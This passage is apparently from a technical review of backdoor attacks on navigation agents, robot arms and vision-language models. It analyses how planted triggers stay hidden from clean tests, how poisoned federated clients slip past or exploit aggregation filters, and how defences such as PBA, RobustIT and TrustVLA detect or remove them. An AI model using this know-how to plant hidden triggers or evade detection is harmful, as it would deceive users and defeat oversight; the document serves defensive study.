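| Painting | 117 | 27 | 9 | 97% | 72% |
| Door | 104 | 24 | 8 | 97% | 69% |

The true rates may well be close to 100%, but so few routes can't establish that. They also can't show how the agent would respond to a different yoga ball in a different house. The paraphrases support the narrower claim that the wording of the instruction makes little difference on these routes.

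The small number of routes also affects the comparison between training methods. With only the See2Stop loss, which changes the labels, the yoga ball stopped the agent in 75% of trials, or 39 of the 52 pairs. Each of the four routes has 13 instructions, so 39 pairs is exactly three routes' worth. The case for retraining the image encoder may rest on one route where the agent did not stop for the ball. He et al. give no results by route, so this is a guess.

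The 97% attack success rate for the pasted yoga ball comes from a better sample, because its 99 human-written instructions must cover at least 33 routes. But a pasted picture is easier to match to the training images than a real object. The test with RxR-style instructions has the same problem as the main tests, because people wrote only 15 of its 165 instructions. Still, the perfect scores held for both agents and all three objects, so they don't depend on one lucky training run.

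NAW's sample is much larger. The 1,020 R2R instructions for familiar buildings, with about six decisions each, would produce around 600 marked steps. If these were independent, chance would shift the ASR by about three percentage points either way. Training is a greater source of uncertainty, because Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. A different set of five malicious houses might have produced a stronger or weaker backdoor.

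### Activation without the trigger

A backdoor can also activate without a trigger. *BEAT* measures how often this happens in 100 scenarios with no trigger object. Its contrastive training reduced false activations to zero, but by the same calculation as before, zero in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

*BEAT* can recognise false activations because its agents write down their reasoning, including claims to have seen a knife that isn't there. HAMT and EnvDrop only choose moves, so when one of them stops too early, it may have mistaken something for the trigger or made an ordinary error. To separate the two, a researcher would have to run a clean agent on the same routes and count how many more early stops the backdoored agent makes. The rate also depends on whether stops are counted per decision or per route. An agent that wrongly stops at 1% of its decisions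 will wrongly stop on about 6% of routes with six decisions.

*TrojanWorld* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, measures how often an agent comes close to the attacker's chosen action when no trigger is present, because occasional false activations may barely change the agent's total reward. Neither NAW nor the IPR Backdoor has such a figure. He et al. also exclude the house that contains the trigger from their clean tests. This keeps the real trigger out of the clean scores, but it also removes every route in that house on which the agent never sees the trigger.

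### Triggers that leak

A backdoor can also respond to things that resemble its trigger, which trigger-free tests can miss. Chang, Kanhere and colleagues (2026) call this trigger leakage in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* and measure it with the neighbour leakage rate, the share of look-alike triggers that set off the attacker's behaviour.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 questions about photographs. In some examples, they added a trigger to the image and changed the correct answer to "clown". The trigger was a small emoji-like icon, a short piece of text, or a patch with a computer-optimised pattern. They then tested the model on clean images, on images with the true trigger, and on images with either of two look-alikes. The table shows the results with 3% of the examples poisoned.

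| Trigger | Correct answers on clean images | ASR | False activation on clean images | First look-alike | Second look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icon | 72.4% | 99.4% | 1.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Text | 72.4% | 98.6% | 1.4% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Patch | 27.2% | 79.8% | 64.2% | 82.4% | 78.8% |

The icon triggers the backdoor nearly every time, but so do look-alike icons. The patch hardly qualifies as a backdoor, since the model answers "clown" to most clean images. When only 1% of the examples were poisoned, none of the triggers worked. Chang and colleagues chose the look-alike icons and patches by hand, so the success rates for look-alikes depend on how closely they resembled the real triggers.

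Text allows a more exact test because one can count how many characters differ from the true trigger. Leakage decreased as the text became less similar to the trigger, but it extended to less similar text when more of the training data was poisoned. With 30% of examples poisoned, strings that differed by nine characters still activated the backdoor more than half the time. The trigger and similar strings changed the model's representation of an image in nearly the same direction. The training data also did not teach the model to distinguish them, because every example with text of this kind had the attacker's answer.

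An attacker can supply that reason by adding examples that pair a look-alike with the normal answer. When Chang and colleagues added as many of these as poisoned examples, the model responded almost only to the exact trigger. *BEAT*'s contrastive pairs are similar, but they contrast the trigger's presence with its absence, so they don't directly teach an agent to tell one knife from another.

The same remedy was less reliable when the model had to write a plan of action for a household robot. The word "Immobulus" in the image led Qwen2.5-VL to include the attacker's action in 96% of tests, and altered versions of the word did so in 80 to 92%. With look-alikes in the training data, the true word worked in only 72%, while the altered versions still worked in 72 to 92%. The reported rates for the robot plans are all multiples of four percentage points, which suggests only about 25 trials for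 each. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the attacker's action.

Chang and colleagues did not test navigation, so it is unclear how far their rates apply to agents trained on R2R or RxR. For the IPR Backdoor, the obvious look-alikes would be other balls and paintings. For NAW, they would be other noise patterns, camera faults and heavily compressed images. An agent that walked towards any noisy view would do as well in NAW's tests as one that recognised only the attacker's pattern. It would also navigate normally on clean routes, because the photographs there contain no such noise.

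Leakage can help the attacker, because if any yoga ball triggers the backdoor, the attacker doesn't need to photograph the one in the victim's house. But it also makes the owner more likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

### What a full report on R2R or RxR would contain

In a full test, the agent would move freely from the start of each route, with the attacker's triggers in place. The test would measure how often the agent encounters a trigger, how often it is still on the attacker's route after each move, and how often it stops within three metres of the end of that route. An unattacked agent would go through the same test.

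The nDTW path-similarity score would show how closely the agent followed the attacker's route. This score also needs a control. In the corridor from the earlier example, an agent that ignores the attacker and walks to E still scores 0.45 against the route to Z because the two routes share their first three viewpoints.

To measure false activations, the report would need results from routes without any trigger and routes with look-alikes, such as other paintings or noise patterns. It would give results for each route and building, so readers could see whether a few paraphrased instructions dominate the average.

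Finally, the researchers would train the agent several times and report how much the results vary. For NAW, each run should use a different set of malicious houses. For the IPR Backdoor, a full training run takes about four and a half days on one GPU, so five would take just over three weeks.

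## Why scores on clean test routes can stay the same

In unseen R2R buildings, the federated EnvDrop agent succeeded on 46.5% of clean routes both without an attack and after the NAW attack planted a backdoor in it. Four things could explain this: the clean test contains no triggers, most training steps still teach normal navigation, a distinctive trigger is easy to learn as an exception, and the attacker alters only a small share of the data. The clean test lacks triggers by definition, but experiments can test the other three explanations. The small share of altered data explains less than one might expect.

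### How large the differences are

Zhang and colleagues compared NAW with Badnets and with DBA, a distributed backdoor attack designed for federated learning. The table gives success rates on clean routes in unseen buildings.

| Dataset and agent | Unattacked | NAW | Badnets | DBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, EnvDrop | 46.5% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 44.2% |
| R2R, CLIP-ViL | 53.4% | 52.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
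| RxR, EnvDrop | 33.5% | 33.2% | 31.2% | 32.1% |
| RxR, CLIP-ViL | 39.4% | 38.4% | 38.1% | 38.5% |

In the same buildings, the attack success rate was 79 to 92% for Badnets, 66 to 85% for NAW and 55 to 71% for DBA. Badnets controlled the agent's next move more often than NAW did, but it also impaired normal navigation more. DBA doesn't fit a simple trade-off, because on R2R it had a lower attack success rate than NAW and still impaired normal navigation more.

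Zhang and colleagues conclude that Badnets and DBA fail the basic requirement of a backdoor because the attacked agents navigate worse than unattacked ones. This is a strict standard, since few users could compare an agent with an unattacked copy. CLIP-ViL with the Badnets backdoor still scores higher on R2R than the unattacked EnvDrop, so nobody would suspect an attack from its score alone.

Some of these gaps are also too small to interpret. R2R has 21,567 instructions for 90 buildings, so the 11 unseen validation buildings would have about 2,600 if every building had an equal share. The standard error of a success rate of 53.4%, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, would then be

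$$\sqrt{\frac{0.534 \times 0.466}{2600}} \approx 0.01,$$

or one percentage point. It rises to 1.7 points if only the routes are independent, because three instructions describe each route. For the difference between two agents, what matters is how often one succeeds where the other fails. If that happens on a fifth of the instructions, the standard error of the difference is between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

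By this measure, the choice of test routes is unlikely to explain the 4.4 points that EnvDrop lost with Badnets. CLIP-ViL's losses of 1.2 to 1.9 points on R2R are borderline, and we can't tell from the differences between the three attacks on that agent which is best hidden.

Scores also vary between training runs, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. Comparing their unattacked agents with Zhou and Wang's gives a rough idea of the size of this variation. Zhou and Wang's federated EnvDrop succeeded on 47.5% of unseen R2R routes, one percentage point more than Zhang and colleagues' version, although its clients trained for three passes per round instead of five. The two teams' CLIP-ViL agents trained for the same number of passes and had the same success rate, 53.4%, but the nDTW path-similarity score was 47.8 for Zhou and Wang's agent and 44.4 for Zhang and colleagues'. This difference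 is larger than any change in nDTW that the three attacks produced.

NAW may still slightly reduce performance on clean routes. When familiar buildings are included, it lowered the success rate in six of eight comparisons, and the average change over all eight was a loss of 0.4 points. Another clean score changed more. In unseen RxR buildings, the CLIP-ViL agent came within three metres of the goal but failed to stop there on 10.7% of routes without an attack and 15.3% with NAW. This might be because NAW's malicious clients don't reward the agent for stopping at the goal. However, the figure was almost as high with Badnets, which according to Zhang and colleagues changes only images and target viewpoints, and no other combination of agent and dataset shows a similar jump.

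### A test without triggers

Suppose that a share $r$ of test routes contained a trigger. The overall success rate would be

$$SR = (1-r)\,SR_{\text{clean}} + r\,SR_{\text{triggered}}.$$

A clean test has no triggered routes ($r = 0$), so the agent's success on triggered routes does not affect the score. Adding more clean routes would make the estimate of $SR_{\text{clean}}$ more precise but would give no information about $SR_{\text{triggered}}$. SPL and nDTW have the same limitation. Even if the trigger appeared in 1% of the test routes and made the agent fail on all of them, EnvDrop's success rate would fall only from 46.5% to 46.0%.

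This explains why a clean test can't show what the agent does at a marker, but not why the agent still navigates well without one. Altered training data could easily have damaged normal navigation, as the result for Badnets on EnvDrop suggests.

### Training steps that still teach navigation

In NAW, the agent has plenty of correct examples to learn normal navigation from, because 56 of the 61 houses are benign and the five malicious ones keep the correct labels at 70% of their steps.

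The IPR Backdoor is a harder test because no honest clients dilute the damage. He et al. altered a fixed share of every training batch. After imitation learning, HAMT succeeded on 56.6% of clean routes when that share was 5% and on 56.1% when it was 20%. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 66.1% and 66.2%. Quadrupling the share made no detectable difference, though the attack also used its Consistency loss to keep the image encoder's response to clean views from changing.

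Clean success rates can fall even when the labels are correct at most steps. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of malicious clients from five to all 61. The labels would still be correct at 70% of steps with 61, but EnvDrop's clean success rate already fell visibly with 20. The rewards could be part of the reason. With 20 malicious clients, the agent no longer gets a reward for stopping at the goal in a third of the houses, and with 61 it gets no such reward in any house. The IPR Backdoor keeps the normal reward wherever the trigger is absent, so its clean training is less disturbed than the share of altered data suggests.

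The household agents in *BEAT* also became worse at ordinary tasks, even though their training data still included normal demonstrations. In one set of tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 36% of ordinary tasks after training on normal demonstrations alone, but on only 14% after training on a mixture of normal and malicious ones. After the mixed training, it mistakenly activated the backdoor in 19.5% of trigger-free scenes. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the tasks and always caused failure, they would explain only about seven points of the 22-point drop, and the rest must have another cause.

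### Learning an exception with little interference

A simplified model shows when training on marked steps disturbs behaviour at unmarked ones. Suppose that the agent scores a view by multiplying its features $x$ with a set of weights. The trigger changes the features to $x + d$, where $d$ is at right angles to $x$. A poisoned training step that pushes up the score of the marked view changes the weights in proportion to $x + d$. This raises the score of the marked view in proportion to $|x|^2 + |d|^2$, but it also raises the score of the same view without the trigger, in proportion to $|x|^2$. The ratio between the two effects is

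$$\frac{|x|^2+|d|^2}{|x|^2} = \frac{1}{\cos^2\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the features of the clean view and those of the marked one.

*BadVLA* (2025), a study of backdoors in robot arms, retrained a model's perception to separate the two kinds of image, which lowered this cosine from 0.98 to 0.21. In the simplified model, the ratio is 1.04 at a cosine of 0.98, so a step that teaches the agent to enter a marked bedroom makes it almost equally likely to enter the bedroom when it is unmarked. At 0.21 the ratio is about 23, and the step hardly changes what the agent does in the clean view. Real networks are not linear, and training on clean steps would correct some of the interference, but the calculation shows why a trigger that barely changes the features is hard to learn without side effects. NAW's noise probably avoids this problem because it covers a whole view.

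A backdoor seems to reduce accuracy on clean examples more when its trigger is harder to recognise. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), the trigger is a mismatch between an image and its text. When the text named the wrong object, most models lost less than 1% of their accuracy on clean examples. When it named the wrong colour, such as "red" for a white curtain, some lost more than 2%, and false activations rose above 2%. Colours may have been harder for the models to check than objects, though the models only responded to single images and did not navigate.

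Everyday objects can also be triggers. Li and colleagues tried a cup, a wine bottle and popcorn as triggers for a robot arm. Clean performance was about 98% with each, and the arm carried out the attacker's movements in at least 98.9% of trials.

*BEAT*'s contrastive training, which teaches the agent to distinguish scenes with the trigger from scenes without it, restored the clean scores of both open models. Qwen2-VL, for example, succeeded on 32% of ordinary tasks after normal training, 17% after mixed training and 34% after the contrastive stage. That stage also included further training on the demonstrations, which may account for some of the recovery.

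### Training the trigger and the task separately

*BadVLA* avoids most of the conflict between the backdoor and the task by training them in two stages. The attacker first retrains the model's perception with the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| f(x_i) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_i) \right\|^2 - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| f(x'_i) - f(x_i) \right\|^2 .$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the features of a clean input, $f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)$ is the original model's features for that input, and $f(x'_i)$ is the features of the same input with the trigger added. The left-hand sum keeps clean features close to the original ones. The right-hand sum, weighted by $\alpha$, pushes triggered features away from clean ones. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception part of the model and trains the rest on clean data only.

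No training example in this method pairs the trigger with a wrong action, so no altered labels interfere with learning the task. When the trigger appears, the parts of the model that choose movements receive features unlike any they were trained to use, and the arm drifts off course.

The backdoored OpenVLA model, triggered by a small block of pixels, succeeded in 95.0 to 96.7% of clean trials across four sets of tasks, compared with 95.0 to 98.3% for the original model. The backdoored model failed every trial in which the block was visible. These percentages are consistent with 60 trials per test, which would make the largest drop, 3.3 points, a difference of two trials.

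The clean score depends on specific parts of the attack method. Removing the term that keeps clean features in place lowered average clean success from 95.9% to 74.2%, and removing the second stage lowered it to zero. Removing only the term that separates triggered features left clean success at 92.1%, but the trigger then had almost no effect.

However, the attacker can't choose what the arm does. A navigation agent with this kind of backdoor might wander or stop at random when it saw the trigger, but it would not walk towards a marked door. To make an agent do that, NAW has to train it on altered labels.

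### Why consistent labels do less damage

*BadVLA* also tested ordinary data poisoning, which added the trigger to some images and paired them with random movements. The resulting models failed every trial, with or without the trigger. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller drop in clean performance from random movements and a way to avoid most of it. Their trigger is the position of a robot arm's joints at the start of a task, rather than an object. The poisoned examples taught random movements in one version of the attack and the reverse of the correct movement at every step in the other. The table shows their results for the SmolVLA model, averaged over five tasks on a real arm.

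| Poisoned labels | Success without the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | – |
| Random movements | 75.5% | 71.0% |
| Reversed movements | 90.8% | 90.5% |

Random labels were worse for the attacker in both respects. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model treats them as outliers because they vary so much, so it can't learn a consistent response to the trigger. How much the reversed labels reduce clean success is uncertain. The table shows a loss of 0.5 points, but in the paper's main comparison, the same attack on the same model left clean success at 88.8%, which would be a loss of 2.6 points.

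The same reasoning applies to navigation. Suppose noise covers one of the views at a step with four options, but the label is chosen at random from the four. The agent's best strategy is to give each option a probability of 0.25, so its average loss stays at $\log 4$, or 1.39. At every such step, the gradient still raises the labelled option's logit with a strength of 0.75 and lowers each of the other three with a strength of 0.25. These gradients cancel out on average, but they never shrink, and they act on weights that the agent also needs for ordinary navigation. In NAW, the label is always the marked view, so the gradients shrink once the agent has learned to follow the marker.

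Guo and colleagues also ran *BadVLA*'s attack on their real robot arm. OpenVLA's average clean success over the five tasks fell from 92.7% to 89.7%, and SmolVLA's fell from 91.3% to 85.0%. Separate training may therefore protect clean scores less well outside the simulations it was designed for.

### How much altered data is too much

NAW poisons about 2.5% of all training steps if the 61 houses hold equal amounts of data. If the five malicious houses each held twice as much data as each of the other houses, the rate would be about 4.5%.

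A small rate sounds like a sufficient reason for unchanged clean scores, but the experiments don't follow it closely.

| Attack and setting | Altered share of training data | Effect on clean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NAW, 5 malicious clients, marker at 30% of their steps | 2.5% | Loss of 0 to 1.2 points on R2R |
| NAW, 5 malicious clients, marker at 50% of their steps | 4.1% | Loss of nearly 3 points (CLIP-ViL) or 6 (EnvDrop) |
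| NAW, 15 malicious clients, marker at 30% of their steps | 7.4% | Small enough to count as a backdoor |
| NAW, 20 malicious clients, marker at 30% of their steps | 9.8% | Visible loss for EnvDrop, unstable training for CLIP-ViL |
| IPR Backdoor, HAMT | 20% | No measurable loss |

The shares for NAW assume equal houses, and Zhang and colleagues accept the 15-client setting as meeting the requirements of a backdoor. The agent lost several points when the marker was at half of the steps in five houses, even though the overall share of altered steps was lower than with 15 malicious clients. Concentrating the altered steps in a few houses seems to do more harm than spreading them over many.

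One possible reason is that few routes in those houses are free of the marker. When it appears at 30% of steps, about 12% of routes with six decisions contain no marker. At 50%, fewer than 2% do, and the malicious client has almost no examples of following an instruction from start to finish. The loss is also larger than one would expect if the five houses had contributed nothing, since the agent would still have had 56 others to learn from. The updates from the malicious houses probably interfere with what the agent learns from the others.

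An attacker gains little from marking a large share of steps. For EnvDrop, the attack success rate was high when 30% or 50% of steps carried the marker, while the results at 10% and 100% were similar to each other. For CLIP-ViL, marking more steps made the attack less successful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too much altered data damages the agent's understanding of the scene and makes the marker harder to recognise. If so, the attacker can keep clean scores high without giving up much control.

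With more malicious clients, the backdoor developed faster in both agents and ended up stronger in EnvDrop. CLIP-ViL's clean success rate also fluctuated more during the first 100 rounds of training. The server tests the shared model after every round, so its operator could notice this instability long before training ends, even if the final score looked normal.

### False activations too rare to notice

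A backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger must lower the clean success rate, but the loss can be very small. Suppose that an agent succeeds on 53.4% of clean routes, that each route has six decisions, and that the backdoor activates by mistake with probability $q$ at each decision. If every mistake ruins the route, the success rate becomes

$$53.4\% \times (1-q)^6 .$$

| False activations per decision | Routes with at least one | Clean success rate |
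|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 53.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 39.3% |
| 10% | 46.9% | 28.4% |

If the backdoor activates falsely on 0.1% of decisions, the score falls by 0.3 points, which is far below the sampling error. Even a two-point loss could be due to chance, but it could also mean a false activation on nearly 4% of routes. For a robot that makes 20 trips a day, that would be about five affected trips a week.

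The formula also assumes the worst case. An agent that walks towards an imagined marker may find its way back, and one that stops by mistake within three metres of the goal still succeeds. False activations would then lower the clean score even less. In an extreme example from *BEAT*, the model InternVL3 activated the backdoor in 81.3% of trigger-free scenes in one set of tasks after mixed training, yet its success rate on ordinary tasks only fell from 24% to 16%. Many of the false activations must have occurred in tasks that the agent either would have failed anyway or still completed.

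### When the trigger is as common as a door

The IPR Backdoor agent triggered by a door had a normal clean score, which shows that it didn't stop at every door in the houses used in the clean test. For simplicity, He and colleagues left the house containing the trigger out of that test, so the score doesn't show how the agent behaves there.

Including that house might have barely changed the score. The attack test for the door used 24 instructions written by people. If those are all the R2R instructions that lead past it, they make up about 0.9% of the unseen validation set. An agent that stopped too early on all of them would lose about 0.6 points, again less than the sampling error. But an agent that failed every route in one of 11 equally large houses would lose six points. The effect would depend on how many routes pass the object and whether the agent also responds to similar objects.

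Doors within one house often share a design, so the doors most likely to resemble the trigger are in the house that the clean test omits. The attack test would miss stops at these doors too, because it counts only what the agent does where the real trigger is in view, and a program moves the agent along the route even if it stopped earlier. An agent that stopped at every door in that house could therefore have a perfect attack success rate and a normal clean score. Testers could check for this by letting the agent move freely on routes in that house that never pass the trigger.

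## Detecting and removing a planted behaviour

In each round of federated training, the server has to decide which of 12 updates to trust without seeing the data behind them. A poisoned update is hard to spot partly because honest updates vary from house to house. Zhang and colleagues add that a client trains for only a few passes before it sends its update, so a poisoned update has little time to move away from the rest. They also point out that a few parameters usually account for most of an update's size, while an attack may show up mainly in small changes to many others.

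### Filters that strengthen the attack

Several rules replace plain averaging to limit the influence of unusual updates. The median rule takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest few values for each parameter and averages the rest. Multi-Krum repeatedly selects the client whose whole update lies closest to those of its neighbours, then averages the selected updates. Bulyan selects clients in the same way but combines their updates with a trimmed mean. FLTrust requires the server to hold some clean data. The server trains on these data and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own.

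Zhang and colleagues tested these rules and their own defence, Prompt-Based Aggregation (PBA), against NAW. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in unseen buildings.

| Rule | R2R, EnvDrop | R2R, CLIP-ViL | RxR, EnvDrop | RxR, CLIP-ViL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.75 | 0.96 | – | – |
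| Bulyan | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| FLTrust | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| PBA | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The five older rules made the attack more successful in 15 of 16 comparisons. FLTrust also made the agents worse at their normal task. Without any attack, CLIP-ViL succeeded on 39.4% of unseen RxR routes with plain averaging and on 21.3% with FLTrust.

A filter can strengthen an attack because the clients it keeps gain weight. Suppose that all 12 clients hold the same amount of data and the filter keeps eight. If the malicious client is among them, its weight in the average rises from 1/12, or 8.3%, to 1/8, or 12.5%. A filter that chose at random would keep it two thirds of the time, for an average weight of

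$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 12.5\% = 8.3\%,$$

exactly as if there were no filter. The filter therefore helps only if it rejects the malicious client more than a third of the time. If it rejects honest clients from unusual houses instead, it works for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues believe this is what happened with Bulyan. It is plausible, because a malicious client keeps the correct labels at 70% of its steps and may well own an ordinary house.

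Trimming, which discards the highest and lowest values, has a similar weakness. If the unpoisoned changes to one parameter range from −0.5 to 0.6, a poisoned change of 0.4 is kept, and its weight rises to 10% because fewer values remain.

The older rules help against some attacks. FLTrust lowered the success rate of the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) from 0.57 to 0.37 on EnvDrop, though with the same loss in normal navigation performance.

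### Comparing two small vectors instead of the whole model

PBA gives the server something smaller to compare. It adds a learned vector $p_V$ to the agent's state $h_t$ and another, $p_L$, to each word vector $u_j$, just before the attention layer:

$$h'_t = h_t + p_V, \qquad u'_j = u_j + p_L .$$

At the start of a round, every client receives the same values for these two vectors. It trains them together with the rest of the model and returns the changes. The server joins the changes from client $i$ into one list of numbers, $\Delta p_i$, and keeps only the sign of each number, because Zhang and colleagues consider the direction of a change more informative than its size. It then calculates the similarity of every pair of clients:

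$$\mathrm{Sim}(i,j) = \cos\left(\mathrm{sign}(\Delta p_i),\ \mathrm{sign}(\Delta p_j)\right).$$

If the list has 1,000 numbers and two clients moved 700 of them in the same direction, their similarity is (700 − 300)/1,000, or 0.4. If they moved only 500 in the same direction, it is zero.

Next, the server adds up each client's similarities to the others, leaving out one of the lowest values for each attacker it expects. The client with the highest total joins the selected group, and the server repeats the calculation with those that remain. With 12 clients and one expected attacker, the published procedure selects eight. If the server expects three attackers, it selects only four, so a malicious client that gets through makes up 25% of the average. The server then averages the selected clients' weight changes and discards the changes to the vectors, so the vectors begin the next round with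 the same starting values.

PBA is based on the idea that all honest clients learn to match words with views, whatever their houses look like, while a malicious one sometimes learns to disregard the words. The vectors are small and start from the same point every round, which should make that difference easier to notice. PBA worked less well when the vectors were at the input of the model, and worse still when the server compared the attention layer's own parameters instead. Comparing the vectors also takes less computation than the older rules, which have to process every parameter in the model.

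### What PBA leaves in place

On RxR, PBA lowered the attack success rate to 0.41 for EnvDrop and 0.49 for CLIP-ViL. On R2R, it lowered the rate only to 0.64 and 0.76, far above the 0.05 of unattacked agents. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap between the datasets. RxR has more and longer instructions, which may give the vectors more training in each round.

Under the earlier estimate for a chain of markers, these figures suggest that CLIP-ViL's completion rate for a route with five markers would fall from 21% to 3% on RxR. The drop on R2R would be proportionally smaller, from 44% to 25%.

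If PBA excluded the malicious client every time, the agent would have no backdoor, so it must be accepting some poisoned updates. A few may be enough, and training lasts several hundred rounds. In the simplified model of NAW's training, with eight selected clients and a server learning rate of 2, each accepted poisoned update closes a quarter of the gap to complete obedience. Four of them bring the response to 0.68 if honest training doesn't weaken it in between.

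Rounds with more than one malicious client are a particular problem for prompt-based aggregation (PBA), because it gives more weight to similar clients and the malicious ones resemble each other. With ten or more malicious clients in total, or about two per round, Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate near 100% for the defences in general.

PBA also reduced the success of the two older attacks. On EnvDrop, the ASR in unseen buildings fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for Badnets and from 0.57 to 0.29 for DBA.

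A malicious client that adapted to PBA by returning its vectors unchanged raised NAW's ASR by 4 to 7 percentage points. This is a mild test because PBA evaluates clients by their vectors but averages their weights, without checking that both come from the same training. Anyone relying on PBA would first have to test it against clients that exploit this gap.

The paper's table of clean scores contains errors. For EnvDrop with PBA on unseen R2R routes, it gives an SPL of 52.8 and a success rate of 46.5%, which is impossible because SPL can't exceed the success rate. On RxR, one SPL appears as "34.7.3", and the success rate in the same row, 39.2%, is almost six points higher than with plain averaging. That rate is close to CLIP-ViL's 39.4%, so the row may contain scores for the wrong agent. The CLIP-ViL rows look sound and support the claim that PBA does little harm to normal navigation, with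 losses of 0.7 points on R2R and 0.4 on RxR.

### A downloaded model with nothing to compare it with

Someone who downloads a finished navigator, such as one carrying the IPR Backdoor of He and colleagues, can't check it by comparing updates from different clients. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who helped develop the planner attack MuTRAP, points out in Gadget's news report *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one from a third party.

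The buyer can inspect the weights, search for a trigger, train the model further or monitor the robot at work. Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences against a backdoor on R2R or RxR. The evidence comes from studies of robot arms, image captioning, text agents and household planning.

Inspection has given poor results so far. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ΔW Auditing, which resets part of a model's weights, on two backdoored versions of the robot-arm model OpenVLA. Without a defence, the arm lost 100% of its normal success when either backdoor's trigger was visible. After the repair, it still lost an average of 99.9% under the *BadVLA* attack and 60.1% under the other, where the loss ranged from 20.9% to 98.9% depending on the set of tasks. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons and then retrains the model on clean data, badly damaged the arm's ordinary performance.

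### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers, reconstructs the smallest patch that could act as a trigger and removes the neurons that seem responsible, as described in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025). If a tiny patch makes the classifier label every photograph "cat", and no patch of similar size does the same for other labels, the cat label is suspicious.

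For a navigator with the IPR Backdoor, the equivalent would be to search for a small picture that makes the agent stop in any room. NAW would be harder to find this way, because it has no fixed target action and a search that favours small patches could miss its noise.

A search for an object that stops the agent would also succeed on a clean model, since the optimised furniture in the *Hijacking* experiments stopped an agent that nobody had poisoned. Finding one therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. The buyer would need to know how large or conspicuous an object has to be to stop several clean agents of the same design, and would have to train or obtain those agents first.

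### Training the backdoor away

The simplest remedy is to continue training on clean data, which partly works, as ordinary rewards did against the IPR Backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robot arms. After further clean training, three earlier attacks had average success rates of 7.8 to 31.7%, but a backdoor designed to survive such training still had a rate of 95.3%. Clean data never contain the trigger, so training on them can weaken the response to it only as a side effect.

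People who train a model on data they don't trust can try to stop the backdoor from forming. Xun and colleagues developed RobustIT for models that answer questions about images. It makes small changes to each image $x$ and text $t$, and penalises the model if these changes affect its internal representation:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left\|H(x) - H(A_v(x))\right\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\left\|E(t) - E(A_t(t))\right\|^2 .$$

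Here $H$ is a small trainable module that connects vision to language, and $E$ is the layer that turns words into vectors. $A_v$ mirrors the image or shifts its colours, and $A_t$ drops words or replaces them with synonyms. The idea is that a trigger depends on an exact pattern, while the real content of a scene survives small changes. RobustIT also suppresses parts of $H$ that respond unusually strongly. Xun and colleagues report that it reduced the ASR of seven attacks to nearly zero on two captioning datasets and increased the resources needed for training by less than 15%.

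These changes would need rethinking for navigation. Mirroring a photograph moves the archway to the wrong side but leaves the instruction "turn left" unchanged, and dropping one word can remove the turn altogether. The assumption that triggers are fragile is also doubtful, since the IPR Backdoor's yoga ball still worked after colour changes. RobustIT doesn't change the image encoder, so it can't repair a backdoor already in it.

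A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't train the agent to ignore it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied an indirect method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The buyer installs a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains that one away, hoping the unknown one disappears with it. Their agents were copies of the language model Qwen3-8B that handled files, calendars and bank accounts. An original backdoor might transfer money whenever a particular place name appeared.

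Installing a second backdoor with a known trigger was alone enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In about 19%, the original trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action. The original backdoor remained partly intact in about 10% and fully intact in 15%. Huang and colleagues then trained the agents on examples that paired the known trigger with a harmless response. After this, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Teaching the agent to carry on with its task achieved this in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 for teaching it to mention the trigger and refuse. Teaching it to carry on lowered ordinary performance by an average of four points.

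An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When the same model contained two to four, the first step erased only 36% of them. The second step still worked, leaving 19 of 21 backdoors with a success rate below 5%.

A buyer's main difficulty would be telling the five failures in 40 runs from the successes, because they would look the same. Huang and colleagues could tell them apart only because they had planted the original backdoors themselves. When the known and unknown triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original backdoor never kept its own action after the first step. The owner of a navigator would have to guess whether to use an object, a noise pattern or a word as the known trigger. It is an open question whether removing a known object trigger from a navigator would also remove an unknown one.

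### Monitoring what the model sees

TrustVLA leaves the model unchanged and checks each camera image before the robot acts. It relies on a regularity that Fu and colleagues found in both backdoored models. For each small patch of the image, TrustVLA uses the model's own output layer to calculate an uncertainty,

$$EU = \frac{V}{E + 2V},$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens (words and word parts) in the model's vocabulary and $E$ is the total evidence for all of them. In a normal scene, this value differs from patch to patch. When a trigger is visible, it becomes nearly uniform in the later layers. TrustVLA combines this with two related signs into one score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit set on clean runs.

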